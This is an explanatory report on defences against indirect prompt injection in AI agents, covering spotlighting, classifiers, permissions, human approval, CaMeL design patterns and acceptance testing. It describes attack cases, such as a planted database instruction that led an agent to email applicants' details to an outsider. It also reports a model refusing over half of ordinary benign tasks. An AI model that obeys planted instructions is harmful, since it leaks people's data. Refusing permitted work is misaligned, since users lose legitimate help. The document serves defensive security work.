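Some defences make an agent less likely to follow a planted instruction, and others limit the damage if it does. Microsoft (2025) similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower the chance that an attack works, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but describes deterministic detection of injections as an unsolved research problem. Companies usually encounter probabilistic defences first, because vendors build them into their products and they don't change what the agent can do.

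### Cleaning inputs

Defences can start at the form or inbox where outside text arrives. On a lead form, software can cap the length of a message, reject a phone number that contains letters, and remove links and images. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming external content. A field that accepts only a date or a choice from a list can't carry an instruction, so its protection doesn't depend on the model.

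The message field has to accept ordinary sentences, so a filter for it has to interpret them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, a separate model that reads the user's request alongside the outside text and tries to remove instructions while keeping the information the task needs. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which a second model paraphrased the input before passing it to the main model. This helped somewhat, but the second model was itself vulnerable to injection. Li and colleagues found that filters can also remove instructions the task needs.

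### Marking retrieved text as data

Microsoft's researchers developed spotlighting, which alters retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the rest of its input. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything inside it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three forms:

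- Delimiting puts a special marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the marking runs all the way through.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a standard code that capable models can read.

Researchers put a simple instruction into 1,000 documents and counted how often a model obeyed it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, 8.0% of attacks still worked against datamarking and 1.8% against encoding.

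Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks because the model misread the encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend it only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiting because they expect that an attacker who knows the system prompt could easily defeat it.

The results are encouraging but narrow. Every attack was a variation on one request, to reply with a single keyword, and the models date from 2023 and had no tools. The tests don't show whether the defences would stop a stranger who writes a plausible business request to a current agent.

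Google's researchers also found that spotlighting may not work for the intended reason. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. The markers helped mainly by breaking up the strings of text that triggered the model, so the researchers expected the method to work poorly against some attacks. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style can override its markers. Microsoft offers spotlighting as a product feature that can block unsafe content or pass it to a person. Spotlighting takes little effort to switch on, so it is worth using wherever a product has it, but it doesn't justify giving an agent more access.

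### Detection classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that scores text for signs of an injection. Microsoft trained Prompt Shields, for example, on known attacks in several languages and updates it as new attacks appear. The application then has to block flagged text or respond in some other way, and security staff can see the alerts next to those from their other systems.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how much a classifier adds to a RAG chatbot's other defences. Their system screens the user's message, ranks text by its source when building the model's input, and checks the answer before the user sees it. Across 5,080 harmless and hostile samples, it cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. The rate was 38.6% with the best single layer they tested and 35.1% with a published guardrail product. The layers work better together, though the tests used older models such as GPT-4o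 and Llama 3. The screening layer reads only the user's message, so only the other two layers can protect against a planted document.

The system added a median delay of 61 milliseconds, which few users would notice. A bigger problem is that it wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. At that rate, a company whose agents handle 10,000 requests, ten of which involve a planted record, would get about 480 false alarms. Even if the system caught all ten attacks, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and staff who check them would soon expect each one to be false.

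Classifiers also miss attacks that look like ordinary correspondence, as Microsoft's classifier did with EchoLeak. David C is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

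Model developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the developer and user over anything in retrieved text. Ahmed and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with introducing this instruction hierarchy and showing that training on it makes models more resistant. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out such a ranking. Customers usually can't add this training themselves, but they can choose a model that has had it.

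Newer models resist standard attacks much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases on each of five models without any outside defence. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's task in 36.1% of them, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. The cases come from AgentDojo, so the newer models may simply recognise them.

Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks that contained no planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks and became cautious. If they are right, a company would see fewer needless refusals in live use, but the 1.5% would be a less reliable guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. Training can cause other problems too. SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was more likely than the original model to accept an email's false claim of permission.

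Published defences that rely on marking text, spotting attacks or training the model have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. These defences can reduce incidents, but a company shouldn't count on them to protect records that must not leak.

### Narrow permissions and separate agents

*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and SANS, a security training organisation. They regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions and recommend default-deny, in which software refuses every action the company hasn't expressly allowed. An agent whose account lacks permission to open payroll can't open it, even if the model ignores a rule in its system prompt that says "never open payroll".

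The Australian Signals Directorate says that software should check permission at every call, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was granted at start-up and never reviewed. It also says that credentials should expire when the job ends, and that agents should never be able to change their own privileges. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which works only if the labels are correct.

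In Alhindi's test, blocking the functions a task didn't need stopped most attacks with little or no loss of usefulness. In practice, the main difficulty is maintaining the restrictions, because employees who run into blocked requests ask for wider access, and few people ask to have access removed.

A company can also give the job of reading strangers' text to an agent that can do nothing else. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act, with strict controls on what passes between them. Those controls matter more than the number of agents. Alhindi's email reader had almost no powers, yet it often passed on the planted instruction until an ordinary program replaced it.

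David C favours the stricter rule of tying a model's privileges to whoever wrote the text. The Record reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". That limit may be acceptable for an agent that reads web forms, but an assistant that answers customers' emails would lose most of its value.

### Blocked exits

Blocking an exit stops data from leaving that way even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. The company can remove an email tool, restrict it to approved recipients, or show answers as plain text so that no image loads.

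Such a block works only if it correctly specifies the routes by which data can leave. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it had deterministically blocked a method of stealing data through images, along with similar routes, but SearchLeak and ReLeak later got data out of Copilot through images. Salesforce's Trusted URLs had the same problem. Removing a feature is safer than having software judge each use of it. For example, an interface that never loads images does not depend on an accurate list of addresses.

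Network-level blocks are too coarse for some of the routes by which data can leave. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email, where an agent following planted instructions can put sensitive data into a message that looks normal. Blocking all email would prevent this, but many companies want an agent because it can write to customers.

### Human approval

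When a company can't remove a risky action, it can require a person to approve it. For example, Copilot in Outlook drafts an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft calls this approach very effective against data theft and unintended actions, but acknowledges that it makes products less convenient.

The effect of human approval depends on how carefully people look. Suppose an employee approves 60 actions a day and an attack reaches them once a year. That is about 15,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, and few people would still be reading closely. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Even fresh reviewers can miss an attack, as those in *You Told Me to Do It* did.

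Approval therefore works best when requests are rare. A company could let the agent write freely to the employee who asked and require approval only for a first message to a new outside address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if all internal email were also exempt, a planted instruction could make the agent ask another employee to approve something or ignore an alert. They also note that checking an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer and much harder through a voice assistant.

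The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a planted record could lead the agent to treat an action as routine. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should also generate the approval request and show the actual recipient and full content, because an agent influenced by an attacker may misdescribe what it is about to do.

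### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose more limited agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to do this.

| Pattern | How it works | Main cost | What a planted record can still do |
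|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Developers must foresee every request | Nothing, since the model never reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | The agent can't change course when it finds something unexpected | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
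| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task has to split into small, separate judgements | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | The first model has to plan around text it can't see | Distort what the second model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and passes outside text to models without them | The program has to anticipate what the tools return | Change values that the program handles |
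| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer may miss something the user said | Influence the answer, since the pattern guards against instructions in the request |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes ten case studies, one of which is an agent that answers questions from a database. In the safer design, the model writes a query and some code, and the code analyses the results without any model reading them. This design would suit questions such as how many leads came from each region, but the agent can no longer use the results to decide whether it needs another query, and it can't summarise what people wrote.

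An email assistant loses little usefulness by fixing its plan before it reads any emails, because the user's request usually determines which actions are necessary. The contents of those actions are harder to protect. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, the plan must include reading that email, searching for information and sending an answer, and the email can still influence what the assistant searches for and writes in the reply.

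### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system built on the fifth pattern. Suppose an employee asks it to summarise this week's leads and email the summary to the sales director:

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the leads. It writes a short program that fetches the leads, gets a summary of them and sends it to the sales director.
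2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the leads and stores them as a variable, and the planning model never sees their text.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the leads and writes the summary. It has no tools, so a planted lead that takes control of it can only produce a bad summary.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Anything derived from that data inherits the record, so the summary counts as both untrusted and confidential.
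5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the company's policies. One policy might forbid emailing anything derived from the CRM to a person who has no access to it. The sales director has access, so the email goes out.

The planted lead can't add a step to the program, such as a search for other customers, but it can influence existing steps. If the program alerts a manager whenever a lead is urgent, a stranger can trigger the alert by claiming the lead is urgent. If the program takes the recipient's address from a lead, a stranger can choose the recipient. Someone has to write the policies in the last step that are meant to catch such cases.

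According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was far more secure in tests on AgentDojo than spotlighting or limiting the agent's tools, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. In October 2026 they published their own tests on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, comparing ordinary agents, agents that each run CaMeL separately, and a new design called multi-CaMeL.

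| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two weakest results without CaMeL account for almost all of the average improvement. The benchmark's attacks barely work on the newest models, so it can't show how much CaMeL would help those models against better attacks. The reason to use CaMeL with them is its design, which keeps the plan fixed even when an attack manipulates the model that reads the text. The tests ran without policies, so they measured only the protection from fixing the plan.

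The attacks that got past individual CaMeL agents all exploited messages between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records, and a coordinating agent got a summary that still contained an instruction planted in the database. The coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which was supposed to send it to the colleague. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from being added to the instructions.

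On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively. The planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so the developers had to document the exact format of every tool's output. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python for the plans, because its flexibility makes plans hard to check in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

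Public evidence for CaMeL still comes mainly from benchmarks. Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, and Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also recommends this kind of control over data flows to organisations. The known changes to commercial agents in 2026 are more modest, such as Salesforce requiring approval by default for risky Slack actions. A customer who buys a finished agent usually can't rebuild it around CaMeL, but can ask the vendor whether outside text can change which tools the agent calls.

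### Who is responsible

Three parties control different parts of a purchased agent. The developer trains the model to resist injections. The platform vendor builds the connectors, filters and chat window. The customer decides which data stores to connect and what the agent may do. When data leaks, each can point to something another party could have done to prevent it.

Vendors can fairly argue that customers control the permissions. Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed* (2026) describes three layers of protection: defences that customers never see, controls that they configure, and add-on products. The add-ons include tools that give customers a deeper view of activity in their systems. A company that relies on logs to detect an attack should therefore check whether the logs it needs come with the product.

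Customers have an equally fair argument when the flaw is in something they can't change, as with EchoLeak. Microsoft also treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as data theft or an action the user didn't intend, so the vendor may not consider it a flaw if a customer reports planted text that only skewed a summary.

Official guidance doesn't settle the matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, address their advice on design to developers. They address their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators together, without dividing the tasks between them, but tell organisations to define legal accountability and who owns the risk in their policies. David C, writing for the UK centre, says the risk's owner should know that no product can remove it completely. Microsoft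 tells organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to consider injection when designing the interface, the prompts and the system as a whole. That is good advice for a company building its own agent, but a company that buys one has little control over its design.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among risks to language model applications. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using OWASP's work to identify threats, but warns that such lists may omit attacks specific to agents. The ranking helps justify spending on the problem, but does not establish who should pay.

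NIST has not yet finished a standard for agents that a customer could cite to settle a dispute with a vendor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) presents a draft of NIST's new taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST also plans separate sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation.

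It makes most sense for the contract to assign each task to the party that can carry it out. The vendor should be responsible for its filters, its chat window and the isolation of any code the agent runs. It should also give notice before adding a feature that could send data out, and tell customers about flaws even when it assigns no CVE, which Salesforce reportedly didn't do with PipeLeak. The customer must decide whether to connect a store full of text from strangers to an agent with access to confidential records.

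### Applying the choices to the leads agent

The leads agent started with a CRM connector that could read more than the week's leads and a tool that could email anyone. The sales team wants a weekly summary, which requires much less access.

| Choice | At first | Safer setting | What the sales team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records within reach | Leads and other customer records | The week's leads, and a yes-or-no check for existing customers | Account details in the summary |
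| Reading the messages | The agent that holds the tools | A separate model without tools, one lead at a time | Some nuance |
| Delivery | Email to any address | Software shows the summary to the employee who asked | Automatic emails |
| Display | Images and links | Plain text | Clickable web addresses |

The model that reads the messages follows the map-reduce pattern. For each lead, it fills in a few fixed fields, such as product, company size and urgency, and software rejects any value that isn't on the list. Names and employers are also free text, so software copies them into the summary without showing them to a model that has tools. An attacker can still make a planted lead look like a large and urgent customer, which wastes a salesperson's time, but can't use it to request another record. The system no longer has the lethal trifecta, because nothing in it can communicate externally.

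A classifier is more useful on submissions to the lead form than on all of a company's requests. If the form brings in 200 leads a week and the classifier wrongly flags 4.8% of them, someone has to review about ten a week. Each false alarm delays a lead by only a few hours.

If the team later wants the agent to answer leads, the danger is that a reply could contain confidential records. The company could let a model draft replies using only the lead's message and published material, such as brochures and list prices, and have an employee send each one from their own mailbox. A planted lead might still produce an embarrassing draft, but the model would have no confidential records to put in it. Giving the model access to past deals so it can suggest discounts would make a leak possible again, so the company would have to weigh that feature separately.

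### Acceptance tests

These settings are unproven until someone has tried to break them. The company should test a copy of the system with the same model, connectors and permissions as the real one, but only invented customers. Each record needs a unique marker, such as a name that appears nowhere else, so that testers can recognise it wherever it turns up. Emails and web requests should go to destinations the testers control.

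In the first part of the test, testers work without the model and use the agent's own credentials to try everything the agent shouldn't be able to do, such as opening the accounts table or emailing an outside address. This follows David C's advice to assume the worst case. If even one attempt succeeds, a control doesn't work.

The second part tests the whole system:

1. Testers put harmless planted records into every field and store that outsiders can write to. Each one asks for an action outside the user's task, such as sending a marked record to a test mailbox.
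2. They make the requests that employees normally make, many times over, and include runs with nothing planted to measure accidental leaks.
3. For each run, they note whether the agent read the planted record, whether it tried to act on it, and whether a marker left the system. Runs in which the agent never read the record don't count as resistance.
4. They also check whether the agent did the job it was asked to do.

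The company should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to explain away a failure once a launch date is near. The mark also determines how many runs the test needs. If no marker leaves in a series of independent runs, the highest leak rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

*3 ÷ number of runs*

Fifty clean runs can't rule out a leak rate of 6%, while 300 can rule out anything much above 1%. Repeating one planted record 300 times gives less assurance than 300 varied runs, since the model may treat it the same way every time. A reasonable pass mark for the leads agent would be that every forbidden action fails in the first part of the test, no marker leaks in 300 varied runs, and the summaries are accurate in at least 95% of ordinary requests. If the agent tries to send a record and a control stops it, the system passes, but the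 company has learned that the system depends on that control.

The choice of attacks can matter more than the number of runs. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that CAISI's testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in settings they weren't designed for. A company that tests only with published examples may therefore pass an agent that a skilled attacker could control. If an agent has access to valuable records, paying specialists to write new attacks is worthwhile, with the vendor's permission.

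CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide the results that matter. Five attacks on the same agent succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% when the testers tried each one 25 times. The attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files, and file theft succeeded less often than most. The company should therefore set a separate pass mark for each kind of harm and allow far fewer failures where the loss would be serious.

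A pass applies only to the tested system, so the company should repeat the test after any change to the model, a connector, the permissions or the system prompt, and whenever the vendor adds a feature that can create files, run code or contact other services. Newer models aren't always safer, as PromptArmor's results showed. Vendors can also change a hosted product without any action by the customer, so the company should also test regularly, perhaps once a quarter. If the agent fails, the company should disconnect the store or remove the exit involved until the agent passes a new test.
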